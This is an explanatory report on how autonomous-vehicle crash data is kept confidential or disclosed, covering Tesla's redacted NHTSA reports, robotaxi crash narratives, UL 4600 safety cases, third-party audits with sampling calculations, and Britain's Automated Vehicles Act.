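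The *Post* had argued that drivers can already see individual data points on their phones or touchscreens. The judge replied that this does not make the same data public when Tesla submits them in bulk. The judge also held that only a company's own practices matter, so the fact that other carmakers publish their narratives did not help the *Post*. In the judge's view, Tesla could reasonably expect continued secrecy because NHTSA had routinely granted its confidentiality requests.

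That reasoning is somewhat circular, because each request NHTSA grants strengthens Tesla's next one. The agency could probably avoid this problem in future reports by giving notice that it will publish narratives, as it does for most of the form. But it kept the three boxes when it sought renewal of the order in 2026. The ruling comes from one district court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

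### Tesla's driver-assistance reports

The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla used the boxes to redact the narrative in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports. ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* puts the total at 3,763 reports, which would leave about four with a public narrative. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none of their narratives.

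Although these companies file far fewer reports than Tesla, they show that a carmaker can publish crash narratives and stay in business. Electrek openly campaigns against Tesla's redactions, but anyone can check Electrek's count against NHTSA's files.

Tesla also redacts the version field, so the public can't tell whether Autopilot or "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) was in use during a crash (Electrek, 2026), and can't compare the two systems. Electrek suspects that FSD accounts for much of a recent rise in crashes. That is plausible, since more drivers now have FSD, but the public data can't confirm it.

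### Matching redacted reports to known crashes

The redacted reports still include the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Electrek's reporters use these to find the same crash in local news. The reports give the time in UTC, so the reporters convert it to local time and compare it with the time the police gave. They then check that the city, vehicle and death match, and that no other crash that month fits.

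One of the crashes happened on Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, 2025, which is 1:25 a.m. on October 7 in UTC. A crash at that hour on the last day of a month would fall in the next month in UTC, so a search that doesn't account for this could miss it.

By October 15, 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. They include these six:

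| Place | What police or local news reported | What Tesla's federal report added |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | Car left the road and hit a park pool; possible medical episode | Driver assistance engaged, 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | Car stopped in a freeway lane for no known reason; truck hit it | Driver assistance engaged, 0 mph |
| Mesa, Arizona | Car stopped on a freeway at about 3 a.m.; pickup hit it | Driver assistance engaged, 0 mph |
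| Batavia, Illinois | Car turning left hit a pickup, killing a passenger | Driver assistance engaged |
| Moraine, Ohio | A "sedan" hit a motorcyclist | The car was a Tesla Model X, with driver assistance engaged |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Driver lost control and crossed the median | Driver assistance engaged |

A match is most reliable in a small place. Suppose a large metropolitan area had five unrelated crashes in a month that matched the federal record on everything except the time. If crashes were spread evenly through the day, each would have a 1 in 48 chance of falling within 15 minutes of the recorded time, and the chance that at least one did would be about 10 percent. In a town the size of Clute, a second fatal crash of the same model in the same month is very unlikely.

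The check for other candidates also depends on how thoroughly the local press covers crashes. In Moraine, news reports couldn't confirm that the vehicle was a Model X, because they never identified it as a Tesla and called it a sedan, while a Model X is an SUV. A police report or vehicle identification number (VIN) would quickly settle a doubtful match. Electrek has requested police records and asked whether the police received Tesla's raw telemetry or only the company's interpretation of it. The question is sensible because the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* recovered data that Tesla had said it did not have.

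Even a correct match doesn't establish the cause of a crash. Under the order's 30-second rule, a system can count as engaged even if the driver was in control at impact. A headline such as Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms* therefore goes further than the data. In Clute, the speed of 104 mph suggests the driver may have been pressing the accelerator. In Lake Mary and Mesa, the system may have braked for something that wasn't there or stopped because the driver had stopped responding. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and the narratives might show which is right.

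Electrek also infers from some maneuvers, such as the left turn in Batavia, that FSD was in use. This is reasonable but uncertain. Its reading of another New Jersey crash, in which a Tesla went through a stop sign, is weaker. Electrek treats the logged speed of 4 mph as evidence of a rolling stop, but a car that had stopped and was moving off again could have been going at the same speed.

The nine crashes are not a representative sample of Tesla's reports, because all of them were fatal, made the news, and had enough detail available to be matched. They do show that some deaths involved driver assistance that the public did not know about.

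Auditors can also use the method to check for missing reports. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Electrek's reporters flagged the Vineland crash from news coverage before it appeared in the next release of federal data. If a crash like this never appeared, an auditor would have a specific omission to investigate, though the explanation might be that no automation was in use.

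### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla's robotaxis use an ADS, so their crashes are recorded in a separate federal file. For most of the service's first year, Tesla redacted all of its crash narratives in that file too. No other ADS operator did this, and Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all published detailed accounts.

In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of its reports with the narratives unredacted. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarizes them all. The crashes took place in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, with a safety monitor in each car. Two people had minor injuries, and one of them went to hospital.

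In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a stopped Tesla. In a seventh, an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was moving forward at 2 mph. In another, a car reversed into a Tesla, and in another, a dog ran into one. In the remaining eight, the Tesla touched a stationary object, such as a chain, a utility pole, a trailer hitch or a curb.

Remote operators were driving in two of those eight crashes. One drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds are below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey's office, so staying under it doesn't prevent collisions. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes. This is fair, but a passenger is probably just as concerned about the remote operators as about the software.

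Before May, critics could blame Tesla's software for all 17 crashes, while supporters could deny that it had caused any. The crash narratives were useful to both sides and contain little that would help a rival build a robotaxi.

Tesla had filed 22 robotaxi reports by July 2026, according to Electrek (2026). One, about a crash in Houston, was the first in which Tesla listed a remote operator in the field that identifies the driver. In the two earlier cases involving a remote operator, outsiders learned this only from the narratives, so a search of the structured fields would have missed both.

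Tesla has continued to release at least some robotaxi narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about a car in Dallas that hit a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard. One rider reported seeking medical care. Tesla's driver-assistance narratives, which outnumber the robotaxi narratives by more than a hundred to one, were still secret in October.

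The release may also weaken Tesla's legal position on robotaxis. Under *Argus Leader*, a company must show that it customarily keeps the information private, which Tesla would now find hard to do for robotaxi narratives.

### Disputes in California and Texas

Waymo publishes its crash narratives and mileage, but it has gone to court to protect other records. In 2022 it sued the California DMV after someone requested its application to deploy driverless cars. The disputed passages covered how the cars handle certain conditions, when they hand control to a human, how remote staff assist them, and how the company responds to collisions. Hawkins reported in *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret* that the court let Waymo withhold the passages.

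Waymo had a better case for confidentiality than a company that hides crash narratives, since the disputed passages explain how Waymo's technology and operations work. But an auditor would need them to judge whether Waymo's safety argument, including its reasoning about rare hazards, is sound.

In February 2025, Reuters asked the city of Austin, Texas, for its communications with Tesla about robotaxis. Tesla objected that the records contained trade secrets. Under the state's public information law, a city that wants to withhold records in such a dispute must ask the attorney general to decide.

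To keep a record confidential in Texas, a company generally needs "specific factual evidence" that the record is a trade secret or that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped a similar harm requirement from the federal definition of confidential information. The Texas standard helps requesters, but city files are a poor source of crash evidence. Texas bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so a city mostly has what companies chose to send it.

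### A sealed approval and a one-sentence answer

In Europe, a regulator must approve a system like FSD before drivers can use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's "FSD Supervised", a Level 2 system, in April 2026. RDW sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). European Union countries were due to vote in October on accepting the system more widely. Outside researchers could not check the review's reasoning, even if officials from those countries could read it.

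US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can ask questions afterward. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including any decision that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

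The agency sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned a brake standard that requires a foot control, which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. Its public response was a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rivers (2026) reported the response on November 6 in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

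NHTSA has Tesla's full answer and can reject all or part of the confidentiality claim. Some of the answer may well contain engineering secrets, but it is hard to see how all of it could, since NHTSA asked in part why Tesla thinks a public regulation doesn't apply to a car on public roads. The inquiry concerns certification, not crashes, but a claim this broad keeps even the non-technical parts of the answer from the public for now.

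### The companies' arguments

Some of the reasons companies give for withholding data would justify refusing even an auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement, but most justify only keeping the data from the public.

In the *Post*'s suit, Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. The argument is most convincing for data on individual software versions, because a rival that knew the crashes and mileage for each version could see how fast Tesla was improving and which changes had worked.

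NHTSA could meet much of this concern by replacing each version's name with a code. Analysts could still group crashes by version, though a rival might guess the order of the versions from the dates. The argument for withholding crash narratives is weaker, because a collision on a public street has witnesses and other companies already publish their narratives. Some of the harm Tesla fears may also be bad publicity. Under the older competitive-harm test, courts required that a rival be able to use the information, and did not count sales lost because customers disliked what they learned.

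None of this would prevent an auditor who doesn't work for a competitor from seeing the records. The company should not lose its legal protection by sharing them under a confidentiality agreement, because it would still be withholding them from the public.

**Privacy.** Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire response to an inquiry confidential, arguing in part that the full VINs in the file could identify people. The concern is real, but removing the VINs would address it, and NHTSA already removes personal details from crash reports.

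Electrek linked federal records to named victims using only the fields that Tesla can't withhold, which shows how easily people can be identified and how little the redactions protect them. Exact locations would make identification easier still. In the *Post*'s case, the judge called the privacy interest in crash locations "barely greater than *de minimis*" (almost negligible), but wanted more information before ruling. The judge reasoned, correctly, that the spreadsheet does not identify anyone by itself, but a reporter can often find the name in a local newspaper.

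Of the arguments for keeping crash data confidential, privacy is the strongest reason to limit an auditor's access too. Robotaxi logs can include video of passengers and their home addresses, and a passenger might reasonably object to any stranger seeing them. Privacy justifies blurring faces, removing names and having the auditor work on the company's premises, but not withholding the logs altogether, because an auditor can usually study how a car braked without knowing who was inside.

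Crash counts can mislead, and Tesla has more reason than most companies to worry, because its telemetry detects crashes that a rival might miss. Electrek itself accepts that Tesla's large share of the reports may reflect more driving with the systems on. But the remedy is to publish mileage and explain how each company detects crashes, because withholding narratives removes context while leaving the raw counts public.

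Tesla also publishes its own comparisons. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA that Tesla compares crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. Suppose human drivers and a Tesla fleet each had 2 airbag crashes and 5 tow-away crashes per million miles. Comparing the fleet's 2 airbag crashes with the human drivers' 5 tow-away crashes would make the fleet look 60 percent safer when there was no difference. Tesla defends its choice by saying that, of the federal sources, the tow-away data come closest to the severity of the collisions it counts. Even if they do, they may still be a poor match.

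Regulators can mislead the public too. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, NHTSA said that crash rates in Teslas had fallen after the company added Autosteer, its lane-steering feature. A skeptical researcher asked for the data, and when the agency refused, he or she sued successfully (Wolfe, 2019, *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*). The mileage records had large gaps, and among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen. Fear of misleading comparisons doesn't justify excluding an auditor, but this case shows the risk of relying on an auditor alone, since nobody outside could find the same mistake if the auditor worked in secret.

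The report form already requires a narrative, so leaving it unredacted takes almost no extra work. If removing passengers' names took ten minutes for each of the 3,704 driver-assistance reports that NHTSA expects in a year, the whole industry would spend about 620 hours. Sensor logs and video take far more work to prepare, because each recording may show dozens of passers-by.

An audit would also take engineers' time, since they would have to retrieve the logs and explain them. That is a reason to examine a sample of crashes instead of all of them, but a weak reason to refuse an audit, especially for a company that already analyzes its crashes for its own purposes.

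Companies may tell a regulator less if they expect the public to read what they submit. Under the foreseeable-harm standard that the judge applied in the *Post*'s case, a court considers, among other things, whether disclosure would discourage others from giving the government similar information.

However, companies must report crashes, and those that file late or untruthfully risk heavy fines. Secrecy has not guaranteed prompt reports either. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

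The argument that publication discourages reporting is stronger for voluntary information. A company does not have to tell NHTSA about near misses, and it might stop volunteering them if each one became a news story. Publication could also make the narratives in compulsory crash reports shorter and blander. Engineers might write more cautiously in internal documents if an auditor could read them, particularly if the auditor could pass them to a regulator. Some of that caution would be bad for safety, because engineers need to discuss failures frankly. But they already know that a court may order the company to hand over these documents.

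### Who could let an auditor see the data

NHTSA told commenters in May 2026 that it could not release the withheld fields to third parties, even state governments, so an auditor cannot get them by asking the agency. The underlying statute does let the Secretary of Transportation publish confidential information if that is necessary to carry out the law's safety purpose, but publication would disclose the information more widely than a confidential audit requires.

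FOIA and Part 512 do not prevent companies from sharing their own crash data. Tesla could show an auditor all of its driver-assistance crash narratives under confidentiality terms of its choice. California's DMV can contract outside experts to review safety cases, but the federal crash-reporting order has no equivalent provision, so an auditor needs Tesla's permission or a court order to read what Tesla has withheld.

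## Audits with access to a company's internal records

An auditor invited by a company can read records that the company could lawfully keep from everyone else. Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, have both invited auditors in since 2024. Those auditors mostly examined the companies' procedures for managing safety or their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Neither company mentioned any check of its crash reports or mileage when it announced the results.

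### Following one claim from argument to road data

*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) illustrates a safety case with the claim that a system avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the vehicle detects people and maneuvers to avoid them. This argument depends on three smaller claims, and the company needs evidence for each. The evidence and thresholds in this table are invented.

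| Smaller claim | Evidence before launch | Road data that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects pedestrians | It found 9,995 of 10,000 people in test recordings | Staff who review road video find that it missed more than 1 in 1,000 |
| It steers around those it detects | It touched nobody in 50,000 simulated encounters | It passes within a meter of a pedestrian more than once per 10,000 miles |
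| It stops if it can't steer around them | It stopped in time in all 200 track tests | It fails to stop for a pedestrian when it had room to |

An auditor would check the test report behind each result for the software version and test conditions. If all 10,000 people were walking in Phoenix in daylight, the detection result is weak evidence of how well the system would detect people in San Francisco on a wet night.

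The auditor must also check whether the smaller claims together prove the main one. These three don't, because they cover only pedestrians the vehicle is approaching. In October 2023, a Cruise car stopped on top of a woman, and then dragged her because its sensors did not detect her there. Even perfect evidence for all three claims would not have covered that situation.

Since nobody can test every situation in advance, the company has to keep checking its safety claims after launch. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that a value on the wrong side of the threshold falsifies the claim. The company then has to fix the argument, the vehicle or both. A measure of how smoothly the car corners would not normally qualify as an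 SPI, because no safety claim depends on it.

Only data from the whole fleet can refute a claim about rare events. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometers, and the fleet has one in its first 10 million. If the true rate equals that limit, the chance of at least one incident in that distance is about 10 percent, so one incident isn't enough to refute the claim. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5 percent, so a second incident within the same 10 million kilometers would be strong evidence against it.

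An indicator can also stay within its threshold while the claim is false (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). In the pedestrian example, the company would probably count close passes using the vehicle's own estimate of where people are. A vehicle that failed to detect a pedestrian would record no close pass, however near it came. Ford's driver monitoring had a similar weakness when it classed a driver looking at a screen as attentive. An auditor trying to refute the claim therefore needs some of the raw video as well as the indicators.

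Ratiu and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen companies and German universities, suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their checks is for harm that occurs without earlier warning from the indicators lower in the argument. If a robotaxi hit a pedestrian while every figure in the table's last column looked fine, the company would have to ask whether it was measuring the right things.

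### What UL 4600 requires

The best-known standard for these safety cases is UL 4600. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US standards organization, first published it in April 2020. Work on it began after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard's 281-page first edition consists mostly of things a developer might forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tire tread on a newly paved black road. Developers need to address only the items relevant to their vehicle. They can use any sensors and software, but they must explain in a prescribed way why the result is safe.

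UL states that UL 4600 does not define pass/fail criteria for safety or set acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that whoever writes the safety case is responsible for defining what "safe" means. Two companies could therefore both conform to UL 4600 even if one aimed for the crash rate of an average human driver and the other for a tenth of that rate.

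The requirements for independent assessment are also less strict than they sound. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written in 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that experts within the development team assess the technical substance. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. The assessor can be an employee of the company, though Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, has encouraged companies to use an outside firm.

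UL revised its text on external and independent assessment in the second edition, published in March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* still describes conformance as involving both self-assessment and independent assessment. An assessment by a company's own employee is not an independent audit, even if the employee is capable and honest.

The standard, as the FAQ describes it, also did not require a company to show its safety case to the public or any third party. The assessor's report covers how far the company has met the requirements but leaves out the contents of the safety case. A company might not even announce that it conforms. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room."

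UL 4600 is more demanding about what happens after launch. Ratiu and colleagues went through its clauses on indicators, several of which would help an auditor:

- The company must build SPIs into the safety case, collect violations and use them to improve the vehicle.
- It may not rely only on lagging indicators such as crashes. It also needs leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a backup system.
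- It must record which version or configuration of the system each measurement came from.
- Before a software update, it must consider whether the SPIs need to change too.

The standard also highly recommends comparing predictions based on the leading indicators with what later happened. A company that followed all of this would have safety data for each software version, which outsiders lack. An auditor could ask for the data, but the standard does not entitle the auditor to publish it.

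### The argument for making independent audits routine

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) argue that independent audits should become routine for all highly automated systems that can endanger people, including self-driving cars. The 20 authors include NASA engineers, a Swiss Re employee and a former NTSB chairman. Their starting point is that no single regulator can inspect every company and that published AI principles rarely include concrete steps.

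Their audits would have three parts. Before a system goes into use, the developer would assess its risks and how to reduce them. While running, the system would keep an audit trail, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators could reconstruct failures and near misses. Auditors would check that the system follows the rules of each place and industry in which it operates. For a robotaxi, these parts correspond roughly to the safety case, the vehicle logs, and compliance with permits and traffic law.

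Falco and colleagues model their plan on financial auditing. Auditors would apply agreed rules that a company either meets or fails, and would see its secrets without publishing them. Insurers could refuse to cover a fleet without an audit. Courts could treat a missing audit as a sign of carelessness, and agencies could fine companies or shut them down. This plan is appealing because audits could spread through insurance contracts and lawsuits even where legislators are slow to act.

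The comparison with finance is limited because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue and can check a company's cash balance with its bank. There is no such agreement on how safe a robotaxi should be or how much simulation is enough to show it. If auditors had to reduce a safety case to pass-or-fail rules, they would probably favor things that are easy to verify, such as whether the company has a hazard list, over whether the list is any good.

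Auditing methods are also immature. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), which concerns AI in general, describes a gap between principles and practice that is wider for newer safety-auditing methods. The paper treats this gap partly as a reason to require external audits, which could help close it. That is reasonable, but the early audits may give the public more confidence than they warrant.

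Falco and colleagues also concede that their plan needs an oversight board for each industry, perhaps with local branches, and that these would need money and staff. They acknowledge that auditors face a conflict of interest and that, when the paper appeared, auditors were not legally liable for misrepresenting a system's safety. They propose licensing auditors, with fines or disbarment for misconduct. Until then, they rely on auditors being deterred by the damage to their reputation if a system they approved fails. This deterrent is weak if the audit report is secret, because outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor missed the fault or reported it and was ignored.

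Their proposal for a public store of anonymized accident and near-miss data would also be hard to apply to robotaxis, because there are too few operators to hide their identities, as is also the case with pooled crash rates.

### Audits that companies have announced

The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) advises regulators to ask whether a company has passed a safety case audit by qualified independent auditors. Regulators would also need to know what the auditors examined.

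Aurora announced in July 2024 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety management system, meaning how the company makes decisions about safety. Waymo (2024) announced a review by the same firm of its work with police and fire departments, and Waymo (2025) announced two more audits. In June 2026, Aurora and Edge Case, a Pittsburgh safety consultancy, jointly announced a three-month review of Aurora's safety case.

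| Audit | Auditor | Compared against | What the auditor examined | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora's safety management, 2024 | TÜV SÜD | Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) | Policies and programs; interviews, including with the chief executive | Not disclosed |
| Waymo's first responder program, 2024 | TÜV SÜD | AVSC guidance | The program's protocols; closed-course tests | Not disclosed |
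| Waymo's safety case program, 2025 | TÜV SÜD | AVSC guidance and the international standard ISO 15026-2 | Policy documents; interviews | Not disclosed |
| Waymo's remote assistance, 2025 | TÜV SÜD | AVSC guidance | Training and working practices; a site visit of several days | Not disclosed |
| Aurora's safety case, 2026 | Edge Case | UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC guidance and federal safety elements | The structure of the whole case; a sample of its claims | Aurora retained Edge Case |

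The companies published announcements of these audits but not the auditors' reports. Every announced result was favorable. The announcements summarize the auditors' conclusions and quote the auditors, but they omit the detailed findings and any weaknesses the auditors noted.

Other truck developers have made similar announcements. TÜV SÜD reviewed the safety case and functional safety of Gatik, which runs short freight routes, according to The Robot Report. Torc says it engages a third party to assess its safety case, but does not name the firm in its description of the process. Earlier, the now-defunct Argo AI had TÜV SÜD audit its road testing, according to EV Pulse, although US law did not require it. Nuro describes an internal safety management system but is not known to have announced an outside audit. It is unclear whether Zoox has had one.

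Aurora, Waymo and Gatik have each called one of these audits the first of its kind. All three claims could be true because the audits differed in scope, but readers can easily miss the scope when a company cites an audit as proof of safety. FreightWaves' *Third parties reinforce autonomous trucking safety* reports that truck developers use outside validators to support their safety messages to the public.

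### What these audits can establish

As the companies describe them, the audits mainly show that certain procedures exist and, to some extent, that staff follow them. In Waymo's case, TÜV SÜD did more than review documents. It also interviewed employees, watched remote assistants at work and took part in closed-course tests. Checking procedures is useful because a company without one for investigating near misses will probably learn little from them. But a company can follow good procedures and still have a high crash rate or publish an incorrect one.

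Waymo announced in November 2025 that an audit by TÜV SÜD had confirmed that its remote-assistance policies and practices followed industry guidance. Two months later, a remote assistant's wrong answer led to the school bus incident in Austin. The error doesn't mean that TÜV SÜD was careless, since well-trained people make mistakes. An auditor could estimate how often they do by choosing past requests at random, having experienced staff answer them without seeing the original answers, and counting the disagreements. If experts agreed that 5 of 1,000 original answers were wrong, the error rate would be about 0.5 percent. Waymo did not mention such a test.

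The choice of standard also affects how informative an audit is. TÜV SÜD repeatedly used best practices from the AVSC, a consortium run through SAE. Waymo says it has spent years "informing industry best practices". A company with long experience should help write such guidance, but it is then less surprising when an auditor finds that the company follows it than when the company passes a test written by outsiders.

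Edge Case's review of Aurora seems to have been the deepest. Edge Case examined claims and evidence in the safety case, and it chose which claims to check, which makes it harder for a company to hide weak ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims had poor evidence and the company knew which ones, it could offer the auditor 100 of the other 980, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. If the auditor drew 100 claims at random, it would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. Edge Case did not announce how many claims it checked, how it chose them or how many needed more work, so an outsider can't do this calculation for Aurora.

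Edge Case's ties to Aurora are a problem, however. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that Urmson has no role in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. That safeguard helps, but a board normally oversees a company's management, so Urmson still helps govern the firm that assessed Aurora's trucks. Readers can't judge whether this affected the findings without seeing the report.

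TÜV SÜD has no such reported tie to Waymo or Aurora, and it has a large business outside automated driving to protect. But it has audited at least four developers in a small industry. If the developers paid, as is usual for voluntary audits, TÜV SÜD could lose future work after a harsh public finding.

Finally, the software keeps changing. Edge Case began work in the first quarter of 2026, while Aurora was expanding its driverless network and validating new capabilities. Aurora says it has completed safety cases for several product releases. An audit of one release is weaker evidence about the next, especially if the next release lets trucks drive at night or in rain for the first time. Audits of procedures stay relevant longer, because the same procedure may govern many releases, but they provide less evidence about any one release. D'Agostino and colleagues suggest updating the safety case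 after events like a large increase in fleet size or expansion into a new type of area. A contract could require a new audit after the same events.

### A random check of the logs

An audit could test a company's safety figures directly by comparing its crash reports and mileage with the vehicles' raw logs. None of the announcements describes such a check. A statutory inspector might be able to demand the logs, but a hired auditor can see them only if the company agrees.

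Suppose a company's fleet drives 100 million miles in a year and has 400 crashes that the company should report, but it omits eight of them, or 2 percent. An auditor who reviewed stretches of driving at random would need to cover about 31 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight.

It is far more efficient to sample crashes. If the company has an internal list of collisions, the auditor can draw some at random and look for the federal report of each. When the list is long and 2 percent of the reports are missing, the chance that a sample of *n* crashes includes at least one omission is

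1 − 0.98^*n*

| Crashes checked | Chance of finding at least one omission |
|---|---|
| 25 | 40 percent |
| 50 | 64 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent |
| 149 | 95 percent |
| 228 | 99 percent |

For a list of only 400 crashes, the auditor would need to check about 124 for a 95 percent chance, because each crash checked is a noticeable share of the total. The auditor must draw the sample after the company hands over the list, so that nobody can alter the records of the chosen crashes first.

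This method finds crashes that the company knew about and did not report. It can't find crashes missing from the internal list, so the auditor also needs to search the whole fleet's logs for sudden jolts, hard stops and other signs of contact. Suppose the search flags 20,000 events, mostly potholes and curbs, and 392 of them match the reported crashes. The other 19,608 include the eight missing crashes. Reviewing about 6,100 of these events at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing crash. At a minute of video each, that would take about 100 hours. Reviewing all 19,608 would take about 330 hours, or about eight weeks for one person, so an auditor with a modest budget might not need to sample.

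The auditor can also test the search on the 392 reported crashes. If it flags only 353, it misses about a tenth of known crashes. It may well miss a larger share of the unreported ones, which are probably gentler on average. For example, a robotaxi that brushes a cyclist at walking speed may hardly jolt. To find such crashes, the auditor would also need police reports, insurance claims and customer complaints.

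If an auditor found no omissions in 149 randomly chosen crashes, there could still be some among the rest, but an omission rate of 2 percent or more would rarely produce that result. If the auditor found one omission in 150 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4 percent.

A 2 percent gap in crash records matters more if the missing crashes are serious. Adding 2 percent to Waymo's published count of 183 injury crashes would bring it to about 187, and the reduction compared with human drivers would stay at about 82 percent. But the published record includes only three crashes with a serious injury or death, so a single missing one would raise that count by a third. An auditor should check every serious crash and a sample of the rest.

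For each crash in the sample, the auditor can also compare the company's narrative with the logs. Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash, for example, left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. An auditor would have caught the omission by checking the video and the record of the car's movement, but not by merely confirming that a report existed.

The auditor should also check mileage, since overstating it lowers the reported crash rate just as leaving out crashes does. The auditor can choose vehicles at random from registration records, read their odometers at the start and end of the year, and compare the difference with the miles the company claims. The logs should show who was driving. If 52,000 of every 60,000 miles a fleet travels are driverless and a person drives or supervises the rest, counting them all as driverless would make the driverless crash rate look 13 percent lower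 than it is.

An audit of internal records depends on the logs still existing. California requires companies to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but a company that failed to notice a collision would have no reason to save the data. The audit contract would have to start before the year being audited and specify which logs the company must keep and for how long.

Auditors need larger samples to detect problems caused by software updates. If the auditor spread 149 crashes evenly over the year, each quarter would have about 37. Suppose an update in October made the company's crash detection worse, and it began to miss 2 percent of crashes. Even with a complete list of crashes from the logs, the October-to-December sample would have only about a 53 percent chance of including one that the company had missed. To have a 95 percent chance of including a missed crash,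 the auditor would need to check about 149 crashes from that quarter alone, or 78 if the quarter had only 100 crashes and the company had missed two of them.

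## Laws that make data sharing a condition of operating

A government that controls access to its roads can demand data for as long as the vehicles run, as California does through its permits, whereas a company can stop inviting auditors. Britain, the European Union and the United Nations' vehicle regulations also make data sharing a condition of permission to operate or sell vehicles, and Congress is considering bills that would create national requirements in the United States. Nearly all the data would go to government authorities, and the laws differ in how much those authorities may pass on.

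### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers vehicles that drive without a person watching the road and ready to step in, which roughly corresponds to an ADS. The Secretary of State for Transport authorizes these vehicles. The safety principles guiding these decisions must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Every authorized vehicle has a company that is responsible for how it drives. If nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. The same company can hold both roles.

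The minister can obtain data from these companies in two ways. The conditions of an authorization or license can require routine collection and sharing, provided that they state the purpose. The minister can also issue an information notice, for example to find out why a vehicle broke a traffic law or whether it still drives safely. A notice can require information in a form that does not yet exist, so a regulator could ask for mileage by software version, and a company could not refuse on the grounds that it had only raw logs.

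The penalties for dishonesty are severe.

| Offense | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Failing to answer an information notice, or answering it falsely | 2 years |
| Giving the minister false or misleading safety information, or withholding safety information that the law requires | 5 years |
| The same, if someone dies or suffers serious injury from a danger that the information would have revealed | 14 years |

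A company can only be fined for the offense, but the person it nominates to answer for its information can also be guilty, as can a senior manager who consents to the offense. The minister can instead impose a civil fine or suspend or withdraw the authorization. Regulations may tie the maximum civil fine to the company's turnover.

In Britain, a company whose safety information is misleading or incomplete has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions, and prosecutors do not have to prove that it meant to deceive anyone. The US federal charge against Cruise, by contrast, depended on intent. If a British company left a similar dragging of a pedestrian out of a required crash report, it would probably have to show how the omission happened despite proper care.

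The Act also creates inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, who look for causes and do not assign blame. They can require anyone to hand over information and can search premises, normally with a warrant. They may investigate an incident that only had the potential to cause harm, so they could examine a company's logs even if there was no collision.

### Who may see the British data

Anyone who receives data under the Act's routine duties or information notices commits an offense by passing it on without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, but it can be two years in prison if an inspector collected the data. The public first heard about the Cruise dragging from a San Francisco city supervisor. A British official who learned of such an event from protected data and told a reporter could face prosecution, although someone who reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful has a defense.

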